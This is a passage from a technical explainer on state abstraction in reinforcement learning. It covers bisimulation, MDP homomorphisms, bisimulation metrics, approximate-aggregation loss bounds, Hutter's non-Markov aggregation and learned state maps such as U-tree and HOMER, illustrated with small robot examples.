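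If the map preserves only the optimal action and its value, an inferior action can have different Q-values in different states of a cell. The estimate for that action is an average of those values, so it shifts with the mix of states in which the agent tries the action. Walsh and colleagues note that the estimates converge if the agent follows a fixed policy while it learns, but may not otherwise. The action with the highest estimate is optimal in either case, because an average of values below $V^*$ is also below $V^*$.

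Jong and Stone found a safe use for maps that preserve only the optimal action. They give the agent extra actions that each last for many steps, and the agent ignores certain variables only while it carries out one of these. It learns the value of these extra actions as it does for any other action, so it stops using them where ignoring the variables does harm. They tested the idea on a simulated taxi task with 500 states, each combining the taxi's position on a grid of 25 squares, the passenger's location and the destination. The destination made no difference to the best action in any square while the passenger waited at one corner, but it mattered in all but four squares once the passenger was in the taxi.

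Jong and Stone had to train the taxi agent 25 times to learn which variables it could ignore, so the method is worthwhile only if similar tasks follow. Variables also have to be tested together, because a robot that stores a lamp's setting in two variables can ignore either one but not both.

### Bisimulation and partition refinement

Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each cell. This condition, in the first row of the table, has an advantage over the others because a designer who knows the model can check it without first finding the best policy. It also makes the perceived states Markov.

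The definition looks circular, since you need to know the cells before you can check whether two states belong in the same cell. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) avoids this with a method from automata theory. The method starts with cells that are too large and splits them until the condition holds.

For the robot on the track, grouping the states by reward gives two starting cells. One contains the two states at the door, which have a reward of 1, and the other contains the remaining four, which have a reward of 0. The next step is to compare each state's chance of moving to the door cell.

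| Position (lamp on or off) | Chance of being at the door next, after "forward" | Chance of being at the door next, after "back" |
|---|---|---|
| at the door | 1 | 0.2 |
| near | 0.8 | 0 |
| far | 0 | 0 |

The near and far states have different chances of reaching the door, so the cell of four splits into a near cell and a far cell. The lamp causes no split. If the robot is near the door with the lamp off and goes forward, it reaches the door with the lamp off with probability 0.72 and with the lamp on with probability 0.08. If the lamp starts on, these two probabilities swap. Either way, the total probability of reaching the door is 0.8.

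A second pass checks the probability of moving to each of the three cells. In the near cell, for example, going forward under either lamp setting leads to the door with probability 0.8 and leaves the robot in the near cell with probability 0.2. The two states in each of the other cells also have matching probabilities, so the algorithm stops with three cells: door, near and far.

The algorithm separates states only when they differ in their rewards or in their chances of reaching cells that are already separate. Every bisimulation must also separate these states, so none can have fewer cells. The algorithm always stops because each pass either adds a cell or is the last.

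Starting from six separate states, one has to merge all three pairs at once. The two near states differ in their chances of reaching each door state (0.72 and 0.08), so one cannot merge them before merging the door states. But going back from the door leads to the near states, so one cannot merge the door states first either.

Exact bisimulation is also fragile. If the robot's motor were slightly weaker with the lamp on, so that moves succeeded with probability 0.79 instead of 0.8, the algorithm would end with all six states in separate cells. Congeduti and Oliehoek (2022), in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, observe that exact matches are rare in most real problems, so merging them reduces the number of states very little. Approximate matches are more common but harder to group optimally. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of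 Markov Decision Processes*, give an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two MDPs are exactly equivalent, but prove that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

### Homomorphisms

Suppose that when the lamp is on, its wiring interferes with the motor, so that "forward" moves the robot back and "back" moves it forward. The partition-refinement algorithm now separates all six states, because the same action has different effects with the lamp on and off. But the task is harder only in that the robot must swap its two commands when the lamp is on.

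An MDP homomorphism allows for such swaps. It consists of a state map $\phi$ and, for each state $s$, a relabelling $\alpha_s$ of the actions, such that

$$R(s,a) = \bar R\big(\phi(s),\alpha_s(a)\big), \qquad P(c \mid s,a) = \bar P\big(c \mid \phi(s),\alpha_s(a)\big)$$

for every state, action and cell. Bisimulation is the special case in which the relabelling leaves every action as it is. With the faulty wiring, a homomorphism that swaps the commands whenever the lamp is on again produces three cells.

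Ravindran and Barto developed this approach. *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) illustrates it with a square grid that is symmetrical about one diagonal. Going east from a square A on one side of the diagonal brings the agent one step closer to the goal, and so does going north from its mirror image B. A homomorphism can therefore fold the grid along the diagonal, which reduces a ten-by-ten grid from 100 squares to 55. Bisimulation cannot merge A and B, because going east has different effects in the two squares.

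A homomorphism reduces what the agent has to learn, but not necessarily what it has to perceive. In the folded grid, the agent learns one action for A and B together, but to carry it out, it must still know which square it is in, or it might go east when it should go north. Likewise, the robot with the faulty wiring must still observe the lamp.

A homomorphism normally requires the merged problem to be an MDP itself. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) drops this requirement and points out that the merged problem can then have far fewer cells and actions.

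### How lossless merging depends on utility

All five conditions depend on rewards, either directly or through the values derived from them. A different utility function can therefore require different cells even if the environment stays the same.

Suppose the lamp on the track lights up when someone wants to come through the door, and the designer changes the robot's reward for being at the door with the lamp on from 1 to −1. The two door states start out in separate cells because their rewards differ. In the first pass, the near states also separate, since going forward leads to the door with the lamp off with probability 0.72 from one of them and 0.08 from the other. In the second pass, the far states separate because their chances of reaching each near state differ. This leaves six cells with one state each. The looser conditions hardly help. Even a map that preserves only the optimal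 action and its value cannot merge any two of these states, because the six optimal values are all different.

The three-cell map was lossless for the old reward but fails for the new one. A utility function over the perceived states door, near and far must give the door a single number, so it cannot express the new goal. The robot also cannot respond to the lamp. Suppose it starts at the door and the lamp is equally likely to be on or off. If its actions depend only on its position, its expected reward is exactly 0 at every step, because whenever it is at the door, rewards of 1 and −1 are equally likely. The best policy over all six states backs away from the door when the lamp is on and returns when it is off, and has a value of 3.21.

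| Reward | Cells under bisimulation |
|---|---|
| 1 at the door | door, near, far |
| 1 while the lamp is off | lamp on, lamp off |
| 1 at the door with the lamp off, −1 at the door with the lamp on | all six states separate |

Neither of the first two maps can express the other's utility function. If the robot recorded its experience only in terms of door, near and far, a new map does not help it reuse those records, because they contain nothing about the lamp.

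### When the utility function is not yet known

If the designer may later choose any utility function over physical states, a map cannot safely merge any two states, because some utility function assigns them different utilities.

Designers can usually say more than that. They may know that utility will depend only on certain facts, such as the robot's position. Dean and Givan's algorithm accepts any starting cells, so designers can first group the states that agree on those facts, then split the cells until the states within each one have matching transition probabilities. The result is lossless for every utility function that depends only on the chosen facts. On the track, this gives three cells if utility depends only on position and six if it depends on position and the lamp.

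It is not enough to find the lossless cells for each possible utility function separately and then keep every distinction that any of them makes. Suppose a fair coin toss decides between two outcomes in each of two states. In $s$, the door is shut and the lamp on, or the door is open and the lamp off. In $s'$, the door is shut and the lamp off, or the door is open and the lamp on. A utility function that scores only the door has the same expected value in both states, because the door has an even chance of being shut in each, and the same holds for one that scores only the lamp. But a utility function that gives 1 when the door is shut and the lamp is on, and 0 otherwise, has an expected value of 1/2 in $s$ and 0 in $s'$. To allow for such combinations, the starting cells must record both facts together.

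If utility will depend only on observations, the starting cells can group states that look the same to the sensors. Bisimulation may then keep more distinctions than the agent needs, depending on what the agent can see. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) compares bisimulation with trace equivalence, which matches two states if they give the same probabilities of future observations, as in Kosoy's definition of instrumental states. Suppose an agent guesses the result of a coin toss and sees only whether it guessed correctly. In one state the coin lands before the guess, and in another it lands after. The agent has an even chance of winning in both states, and they are trace equivalent. Bisimulation separates them because the first state leads to situations in which one particular guess is certain to win.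 The agent would need this distinction only if it could see the coin.

A designer can also estimate from past tasks what future ones will require. Walsh and colleagues solve a sample of tasks, find the variables that matter in each, and keep them all. Their guarantees assume a large sample. If the sample is small or a new task is unusual, the map may lack a variable that the agent needs. Maps that serve many tasks also tend to merge fewer situations. In the experiments in *Toward Good Abstractions for Lifelong Learning*, state abstraction improved learning across a series of tasks only in the simplest settings.

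## Approximate merging and the number of states needed

Lossless merging requires states to match exactly, and camera images rarely do. The robot can still merge images that differ only in details with no effect. For example, if every pixel of the door robot's camera flickers independently at each step, images that differ only in the flicker are bisimilar. But many details have a small effect, and on the track a slightly weaker motor was enough to rule out exact merging. The light in the door robot's room depends on the time of day, and if the draughts do too, morning and afternoon images do not match exactly.

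A sharper camera reveals more such details. Majeed and Hutter (2020) point out in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* that Markov states built from images must predict the next image, so their number grows with the resolution even if the extra detail does not help the agent earn reward. An agent that learns from experience also can compare only estimates, and fifty trials in each of two identical states will usually give slightly different outcome frequencies.

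Designers therefore look for states that are nearly alike. They need a measure of how alike two states are, and a bound on how much reward the agent loses when it merges them.

### Bisimulation metrics

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2004), replace the yes-or-no question of whether two states are bisimilar with a distance. Its usual form is

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big[\, |R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid t,a)\big) \Big]$$

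$W_d$ compares two probability distributions over next states. If we picture the first distribution as piles of sand, one on each state, $W_d$ is the least work needed to rearrange them into the second, where moving a unit of sand from state $u$ to state $v$ takes $d(u,v)$ units of work. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, we can compute it much as in value iteration, by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly.

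Two states have distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar. The optimal values of any two states differ by at most the distance between them, and so do their optimal Q-values for any given action.

The track robot with the weaker motor shows how this works. Its moves succeed with probability 0.8 when the lamp is off and 0.79 when it is on. To keep the sums short, suppose that the lamp never changes and the robot can only go forward. The two door states then have distance zero, because the robot stays at the door and earns 1 per step in both. The two near states differ in their chance of reaching the door. To turn one distribution into the other, one moves 0.01 of the probability from the door to the near state with the lamp on, at a cost of 1.233 per unit, and 0.2 from one near state to the other. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this gives

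$$d = 0.9\,(0.01 \times 1.233 + 0.2\,d), \qquad d \approx 0.0135$$

This is also the difference between the two states' values, 8.780 and 8.767. The distance shrinks along with the difference between 0.8 and 0.79.

The distance between two states can also be much larger than their difference in value, because it depends on the action for which the states differ most, even if a sensible agent would never choose that action. If the robot can go back as well as forward, the distance between the door and the near state with the lamp off rises from 1.22 to 2.88, but their optimal values still differ by only 1.22.

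Computing the distances takes a lot of computation because each pass requires solving a rearrangement problem for every action and every pair of states. This is infeasible for a table of all possible camera images.

### How much reward merging can cost

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, bound the loss for four kinds of approximate merging. They build a merged model from weighted averages, find its best policy, and use that policy in the original problem. The loss in state $s$ is $V^*(s)$ minus the value of this policy in $s$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, $N$ is the number of raw states, and $m$ is the number of actions.

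| What may differ by at most ε within a cell | Greatest possible loss |
|---|---|
| $Q^*(s,a)$ | $\dfrac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ |
| $R(s,a)$ and the probability of moving to each cell | $\dfrac{2\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma(N-1))}{(1-\gamma)^3}$ |
| $Q^*(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $Q^*(s,b)$ over all actions $b$ | $\dfrac{2\varepsilon\,(m/(1-\gamma)+k)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ |
| $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$ divided by the sum of $e^{Q^*(s,b)}$ over all actions $b$ | $\dfrac{2\varepsilon\,(m/(1-\gamma)+k+\varepsilon k)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ |

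All four bounds are zero when $\varepsilon = 0$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the first is $800\,\varepsilon$. No policy can earn more than 20 in total, so this bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.025.

The second bound is much weaker because small errors in the transition probabilities can add up over many cells. With 100 raw states, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.000013. With one raw state per camera image, the bound would be useless. But the proof uses $N$, the number of raw states, only as an upper limit on the number of cells, so a designer who plans to use a few cells can replace $N$ with that number.

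The last two conditions compare the relative sizes of Q-values. Abel and colleagues find them appealing partly because they could let states share a cell when their Q-values have similar ratios but different magnitudes. However, the bounds also require the sums in the denominators to differ by at most $k\varepsilon$, which limits how much the magnitudes can differ. The proof for the exponential version replaces $e^x$ with $1+x$ and later drops the error. This approximation is accurate only for small $x$, and Q-values can reach 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$, so I would rely on that bound less than on the other three.

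Abel and colleagues tested the first condition on five small problems with $\gamma = 0.95$. They solved each problem, merged states whose optimal Q-values were within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and measured the value of the resulting policy. In a grid 10 squares high and 4 wide, where the agent earns reward only at the top, all squares in a row have the same Q-values. The 40 states therefore merge into 10 without loss, and a wider grid would still need only 10. In a problem with 100 states and random transitions, no two states had identical Q-values, so exact merging removed no states. As $\varepsilon$ rose, the number of states and the value of the policy both fell gradually.

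A taxi problem with 626 states behaved differently, with little change until $\varepsilon$ reached about 0.02. Between 0.02 and 0.025 the number of states fell without reducing the policy's value, and beyond that the value dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which the taxi earns only by delivering its passengers. If a merge hides something the taxi needs to deliver them, the taxi earns nothing. The experiments show how much merging is possible, but Abel and colleagues solved every problem before merging its states, so an agent facing a new problem could not find its cells this way.

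The actual loss can be far below the bound. Suppose the robot on the track can go forward or back, its motor is slightly weaker with the lamp on, and the lamp never changes. Merging each pair of states that differ only in the lamp gives three cells, and optimal Q-values within a cell differ by at most 0.024. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is about 4.7, almost half of the greatest possible total. The robot loses nothing, however, because going forward is still the best action in every state.

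### Merging without the Markov condition

Abel and colleagues assume that the raw states form an MDP. In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, Hutter proves the first bound for any environment, using histories instead of raw states. The perceived states need not be even approximately Markov.

He builds a surrogate MDP, an artificial decision process whose states are the cells. For each perceived state $s$ and action $a$, one chooses a dispersion distribution $B(h \mid s,a)$, which spreads a total probability of 1 over the histories in the cell. The surrogate's probabilities are the averages

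$$p(s'r' \mid s,a) = \sum_{h} B(h \mid s,a)\, P_\phi(s'r' \mid h,a)$$

If the perceived states are Markov, $B$ makes no difference. Otherwise, there may be no history after which $p$ correctly describes what happens next. But $p$ still defines an MDP with finitely many states, so the agent can solve it.

Hutter's Theorem 7 concerns an agent that finds the surrogate's best policy $\pi^*$ and takes the action $\pi^*(\phi(h))$ after each history $h$. If $Q^*(h,a)$ differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between histories in the same cell, for every action, then the agent loses at most

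$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof is short. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap between a Q-value $q^*(s,a)$ in the surrogate and the true $Q^*(h,a)$ for a history in that cell. Now compare $q^*(s,a)$ with the average of the true Q-values, weighted by $B$. Both contain the same average immediate reward. They differ only in the value of what follows, by at most $\delta$, which the discount factor reduces to $\gamma\delta$. The average is itself within $\varepsilon$ of each true Q-value in the cell. Hence

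$$\delta \le \gamma\delta + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The surrogate may overestimate one action by $\delta$ and underestimate the best one by $\delta$, so a single choice loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the loss by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The argument holds for any $B$.

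Theorem 7 is one of four related results. They differ in what must be nearly constant within each cell.

| Within ε in each cell | Further condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $Q^\Pi$, for some policy Π | Π takes one action throughout each cell | the surrogate gives $Q^\Pi$ and $V^\Pi$ to within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ |
| $V^\Pi$, for some policy Π | Π takes one action throughout each cell | the surrogate gives $V^\Pi$ to within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ |
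| $Q^*$ | none | the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ |
| $V^*$ | one action is optimal throughout each cell | the surrogate gives $V^*$ to within $3\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ |

The last row shows how accurately the surrogate estimates value, but it does not limit the loss from following the surrogate's best policy unless $\varepsilon = 0$. The condition on $V^*$ is necessary because, without it, a wrong action can have the highest value in the surrogate even when one action is optimal everywhere.

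### Four raw states merged into two

Hutter's example has four raw states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and actions that make no difference. The map keeps only the second digit, so 00 and 10 form cell 0, while 01 and 11 form cell 1. The numbers below use $\gamma = 0.5$.

| Raw state | Cell | Reward | Chance that cell 0 comes next | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
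| 01 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1.33 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |

The cells are not Markov. From 00, the process is equally likely to enter either cell, while from 10 it always enters cell 1. Bisimulation would keep all four raw states separate because their rewards differ.

States in the same cell nevertheless have equal values, because the differences in immediate reward and discounted future value cancel. The immediate reward is 1/6 higher in state 00 than in state 10. The next state has an average value of 1 after 00 and 4/3 after 10, and the discount factor of 0.5 reduces this difference of 1/3 to 1/6. For state 01, the Bellman equation gives $5/6 + 0.5 \times 1 = 4/3$, the same as $1 + 0.5 \times 2/3$ for state 11.

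One can now check that the dispersion distribution does not matter. Give 00 a weight of $\beta$ in cell 0, and 10 the rest. The surrogate then has a reward of $\beta/6$ in cell 0 and stays there with probability $\beta/2$, so the cell's value is

$$\frac{\beta}{6} + 0.5\left[\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \Big(1-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big)\cdot\frac{4}{3}\right] = \frac{2}{3}$$

for every $\beta$. The same cancellation occurs in cell 1. An agent with the two-state surrogate would mispredict which cell comes next, but it would get every value right.

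*Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* uses the same kind of cancellation in a grid that is nearly symmetrical about a diagonal. In one square, going up leads to a neighbour worth 3.74 and going down leads to one worth 3.01. The paper swaps the effects of the two actions, then adds $0.73\gamma$ to the reward for going up and subtracts it from the reward for going down. The square no longer behaves like its mirror image, so an MDP homomorphism cannot merge the two, but their optimal Q-values still match. The paper proves that the agent loses at most $4\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ under maps that merge state-action pairs with similar Q-values.

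### A state count that does not depend on the camera

Theorem 7 limits how many states an agent needs. With rewards between 0 and 1, every Q-value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Divide this range into intervals of width $\varepsilon$, and put two histories in the same cell if their Q-values fall in the same interval for every action:

$$\phi(h) = \Big(\big\lfloor Q^*(h,a)/\varepsilon \big\rfloor\Big)_{a \in \mathcal{A}}$$

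The brackets mean rounding down. Each action has at most $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)) + 1$ intervals, so there are at most $\left(1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)) + 1\right)^{|\mathcal{A}|}$ cells, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions.

Suppose the designer will accept a loss of $\varepsilon'$. By Theorem 7, intervals of width $\varepsilon = \varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^2/2$ are narrow enough. Substituting this width gives

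$$|\mathcal{S}| \le \left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3} + 1\right)^{|\mathcal{A}|} \le \left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

The second step holds whenever $\varepsilon'$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a larger tolerance would permit any policy.

For $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon' = 1$ and two actions, the bound is $3000^2$, or 9 million states. The agent then loses at most a tenth of the greatest possible total reward, which is 10. The bound does not depend on the number of possible images or the length of the history, so adding pixels to the camera would not change it.

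The bound rises steeply with the discount factor and the number of actions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with the same tolerance and two actions, it is 9 trillion. With three actions at $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 27 billion.

Many problems need far fewer states. If the door robot gets a reward of 1 whenever the door is actually shut after a step, its optimal Q-values are the same for every history, because pushing works equally well whatever the state of the door or the photograph. The robot can therefore learn to push with a single cell.

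### Why the count does not solve the problem

Sorting histories into these cells requires knowing $Q^*$, but an agent that knew $Q^*$ could choose the action with the highest value without using the cells, as Hutter acknowledges. His result shows that a small adequate set of states exists, and that a method for choosing among candidate maps need not require the states to be Markov.

The count also excludes the computation and memory needed to assign a history to its cell. The map from histories to cells may be a very complicated function of the images. Since the cells need not be Markov, the current cell and the next observation may not determine the next cell, so the agent may have to remember more than its perceived state.

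Once an agent has a suitable map, however, it can learn the surrogate by counting. It divides the number of times that $s'$ and $r'$ followed action $a$ in state $s$ by the number of times it took $a$ in $s$. When the cells are not Markov, these frequencies depend on which histories the agent encountered. Hutter shows that they correspond to a particular choice of $B$, and that they approach the surrogate's probabilities under fairly weak conditions. For example, it is enough for the process to be stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics do not change over time and that one long run is representative. Theorem 7 holds for every $B$, so it applies whatever mixture of histories the agent encountered.

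A similar argument applies to Q-learning. Suppose the optimal Q-values are exactly equal within each cell, and the agent's estimates have reached them. The average target of the next update is then $Q^*(h,a)$, which is the same for every history in the cell, so the estimate stays the same on average whatever mix of histories the agent encounters. Hutter suggests that his results may explain why algorithms designed for MDPs often work outside them, but leaves a convergence proof for Q-learning to later work. He and Sultan Majeed returned to the question in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2018). They say that states of this kind help with learning in many problems traditionally not considered learnable.

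### Fewer states for many actions

The number of actions appears as an exponent because each cell records a Q-value for every action. Hutter considered a coarser map that records only the best action and the interval containing $V^*(h)$. With two actions and intervals of 0.005 at $\gamma = 0.9$, this would give about 4,000 cells instead of 4 million. In his Open Problem 10, he asked whether the loss from such a map also shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

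*Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* states that when only the optimal values are close, the policy from the surrogate can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. It cites a theorem in the 2016 journal version of Hutter's paper.

In a small example of what can go wrong, a robot at each step faces one of two situations, each with probability 1/2 whatever it does.

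| Situation | Reward for pushing | Reward for pulling |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 0 |
| second | 0.51 | 0.505 |

Pushing is best in both situations, and their optimal values differ by only 0.01, so the coarser map may merge them. Suppose the robot has only ever pushed in the first situation and pulled in the second. In its records, pushing has an average reward of 0.5 and pulling 0.505, so the surrogate's best policy is to pull every time. This earns 0.2525 per step on average, half of what pushing would earn. The robot would still lose at least 0.25 per step if the two optimal values were even closer. A map based on $Q^*$ would keep the situations apart, since the Q-values for pulling differ by 0.505.

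Majeed and Hutter reduce the number of states in another way, by splitting each action into a series of yes-or-no decisions. With four actions, the first decision selects a pair of actions and the second selects one of that pair. The environment responds only after the last decision, and the agent receives a reward of zero for the earlier ones. The agent uses the discount factor $\lambda = \gamma^{1/d}$ for each of the $d$ decisions in a series, so that the whole series has the original discount factor $\gamma$. They prove that a nearly optimal policy for the decisions is also nearly optimal for the original actions.

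Each decision has two options, so a cell has to record only two Q-values, and the exponent falls from $|\mathcal{A}|$ to 2. The cost is a discount factor closer to 1. The resulting bound is

$$|\mathcal{S}| \le \frac{4\,(d+1-\gamma)^6}{\gamma^2\,\varepsilon'^2\,(1-\gamma)^6}, \qquad d = \lceil \log_2 |\mathcal{A}| \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The table compares the two bounds for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon' = 1$.

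| Actions | Decisions per action | Hutter's bound | Bound with yes-or-no decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9 million | 8.7 million |
| 4 | 2 | $8.1 \times 10^{13}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{8}$ |
| 16 | 4 | $4.3 \times 10^{55}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 1,024 | 10 | about $10^{3561}$ | $5.2 \times 10^{12}$ |

The improvement is enormous for large action sets, but Majeed and Hutter caution that the bound on the number of states is still huge for any reasonable discount factor and tolerance. They did not test the method experimentally, and their cells depend on optimal Q-values that the agent does not know beforehand.

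## Finding a small set of discrete states from experience

An agent that does not know its optimal Q-values has to find a state map another way. It can propose a map, test it on its own history and revise it, or it can train a map to predict something it already records, such as its own actions.

### Splitting states that predict different returns

U-tree, which Andrew McCallum developed in the 1990s, starts with very few states and splits them. It stores the state map as a tree of questions about recent observations and actions, and each leaf of the tree is a perceived state. To test a leaf, the agent groups the leaf's histories by their answers to a further question, such as what the observation before last was, and compares the discounted rewards that followed in each group. If the difference is statistically significant, the agent splits the leaf in two.

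In the coin-flip example, the reward is twice the previous flip plus the current one. After a 0, the next reward is 0 or 1, and after a 1 it is 2 or 3, so U-tree splits its single starting state by the latest flip. It then stops, because the older flip affects only a reward the agent has already received, so histories that end in 00 and 10 have the same prospects.

U-tree judges each split separately, so it can miss facts that matter only in combination. Suppose the next reward is 1 if the last two coin flips differ and 0 if they match. Neither flip alone helps predict future rewards, so the agent has to test questions about both flips together.

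### Choosing the map with the shortest code

Hutter scores a whole map at once, by the number of bits needed to write down the agent's perceived states and rewards for someone who already knows its actions. Take a sequence of $n$ symbols of $m$ kinds, in which kind $i$ occurs $n_i$ times in no particular order. Its code length is about

$$\mathrm{CL} = -\sum_{i=1}^m n_i \log_2 \frac{n_i}{n} + \frac{m-1}{2}\log_2 n$$

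The sum is the number of bits needed to encode the symbols once the reader knows their frequencies. The last term is the number of bits needed to state those frequencies. Each frequency takes only $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits, because $n$ symbols determine it only to within about $1/\sqrt n$.

In an MDP, the states that follow a given state and action form a sequence of this kind, and so do the rewards for a given transition. Adding up all these code lengths gives the score of a map $\phi$:

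$$\mathrm{Cost}(\phi \mid h_n) = \mathrm{CL}(s_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) + \mathrm{CL}(r_{1:n} \mid s_{1:n}, a_{1:n}) + \mathrm{CL}(\phi)$$

The last term is the length of a description of the map itself, which one can drop if all the candidate maps are simple. There is a trade-off between the other two terms. With a single cell, the states take no bits to encode, but the rewards take many. Adding cells can make the rewards more predictable, but it also adds transition frequencies to encode.

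The table shows the formula applied to the coin flips, under Hutter's simplifying assumption that the code for a reward depends only on the current perceived state.

| Flips the map keeps | Cells | Cost in bits | $n=16$ | $n=64$ | $n=1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | $2n + 1.5\log_2 n$ | 38 | 137 | 2,063 |
| the latest | 2 | $2n + 4\log_2 (n/2)$ | 44 | 148 | 2,084 |
| the last two | 4 | $n + 12\log_2 (n/4)$ | 40 | 112 | 1,120 |
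| the last three | 8 | $n + 40\log_2 (n/8)$ | 56 | 184 | 1,304 |

If the map keeps no flips, encoding each reward takes two bits. Keeping the latest flip reduces this to one bit, but encoding the state takes another, so the total is still two. If the map keeps two flips, the reward takes no bits, and the state still takes only one because only two of the four states can come next. This map gives the shortest total code from 25 flips onwards. With fewer flips, ignoring them gives a shorter code.

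Hutter's general formula lets the reward depend on the previous perceived state as well. The two-cell map then determines every reward. At $n = 1{,}024$ it takes 1,081 bits, compared with 1,156 for the four-cell map, so the formula prefers the two-cell map, as U-tree does.

Hutter proposes that the agent search for the best map by random splits and merges. The agent accepts every change that reduces the code length, and accepts a change that adds $c$ bits with probability $2^{-c}$, so that it can leave a poor solution. In the table, the agent has to pass through the two-cell map to get from one cell to four, and the two-cell map has a longer code than either. The agent accepts the step to two cells with probability 1/64 after 16 flips, about 1/2,000 after 64, and about one in two million after 1,024. More data therefore makes the right map harder to reach by single splits, even though it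 makes that map easier to recognize.

The agent can also judge maps only by its own experience. To make it explore, Hutter adds an imaginary state with a very high reward, which the agent expects to reach through actions it has rarely tried. But the agent counts how often it has tried each action separately for each perceived state. If the current map merges a familiar room with an unfamiliar one, the agent will believe it has tried everything in both.

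### Images that reveal their hidden state

To explore well, an agent needs a good state map, but learning that map requires data from good exploration. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy et al., 2019) addresses this problem for block MDPs, which are environments with a small number of hidden states that can each produce a great many images. No image can come from two different hidden states, so a function called the decoder can recover the hidden state from any single image. Once the agent has learned the decoder, it faces an ordinary MDP with few states.

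A door robot is in a block MDP if every image clearly shows whether the door is open or shut. This condition fails if the robot can hang a photograph in front of its camera.

Du and colleagues train a predictor that takes an image and estimates which hidden state and action came before it, then group images with similar estimates. They assume that every episode starts in the same hidden state and that different hidden states have clearly different pasts. Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, need neither assumption. Their algorithm, HOMER, handles episodes of $H$ steps. For each step, it learns a state map and a set of policies that between them reach every hidden state. Once it has policies for step $h-1$, it proceeds as follows:

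1. It picks one of these policies at random, follows it to step $h-1$, takes a random action $a$, and records the image before the action, $x$, and the image after it, $x'$. It repeats this many times.
2. It keeps some of the triples $(x,a,x')$ as they are. In the others, it replaces $x'$ with the later image from a different run.
3. It trains a classifier to tell the real triples from the fakes. The classifier receives each image only as one of $N$ code numbers, which a state map assigns and which the algorithm learns at the same time.
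4. For each code number, it trains a policy to reach an image with that code at step $h$. These policies become the set for step $h$.

After the last step, HOMER uses all its policies to collect data from every part of the environment and computes a good policy for whatever reward the designer has chosen.

The state map emerges in step 3. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the hidden states behind $x$ and $x'$, and let $\rho(s')$ be the share of later images that come from $s'$. If real and fake triples are equally common, the probability that a triple is real is

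$$\frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{P(s' \mid s,a) + \rho(s')}$$

Suppose a door robot without a photograph pushes half the time and does nothing otherwise, so that the door is shut in 65% of the later images. After a push, an image of a shut door is real with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.65), or 0.55, and an image of an open door is real with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.35), or 0.36. Flickering pixels don't change these probabilities, so the classifier loses no accuracy if all images of a shut door share one code. It becomes less accurate if images of open and shut doors share a code.

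This way of merging images does not depend on reward. Misra and colleagues point out that bisimulation could not guide the exploration, because without rewards it allows all images to be merged into a single cell.

### How much experience HOMER needs

Misra and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, HOMER finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The number of episodes it needs is at most of the order

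$$\frac{N^8|\mathcal A|^4H}{\eta^3} + \frac{N^6|\mathcal A|H}{\eta^3}\ln\frac{|\Phi|}{\delta} + \left(\frac{N^5H^4|\mathcal A|}{\eta^2}+\frac{N^2H^3|\mathcal A|}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta},$$

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $|\Phi|$ the number of candidate state maps and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. For each hidden state, some policy is the most likely to reach it, and $\eta$ is the lowest of these best probabilities. The number of possible images does not appear, so a sharper camera matters only if it requires a larger set of candidate maps or policies, and even then only through a logarithm. But the bound grows with the eighth power of the number of codes, and a hidden state that is hard to reach also raises it steeply.

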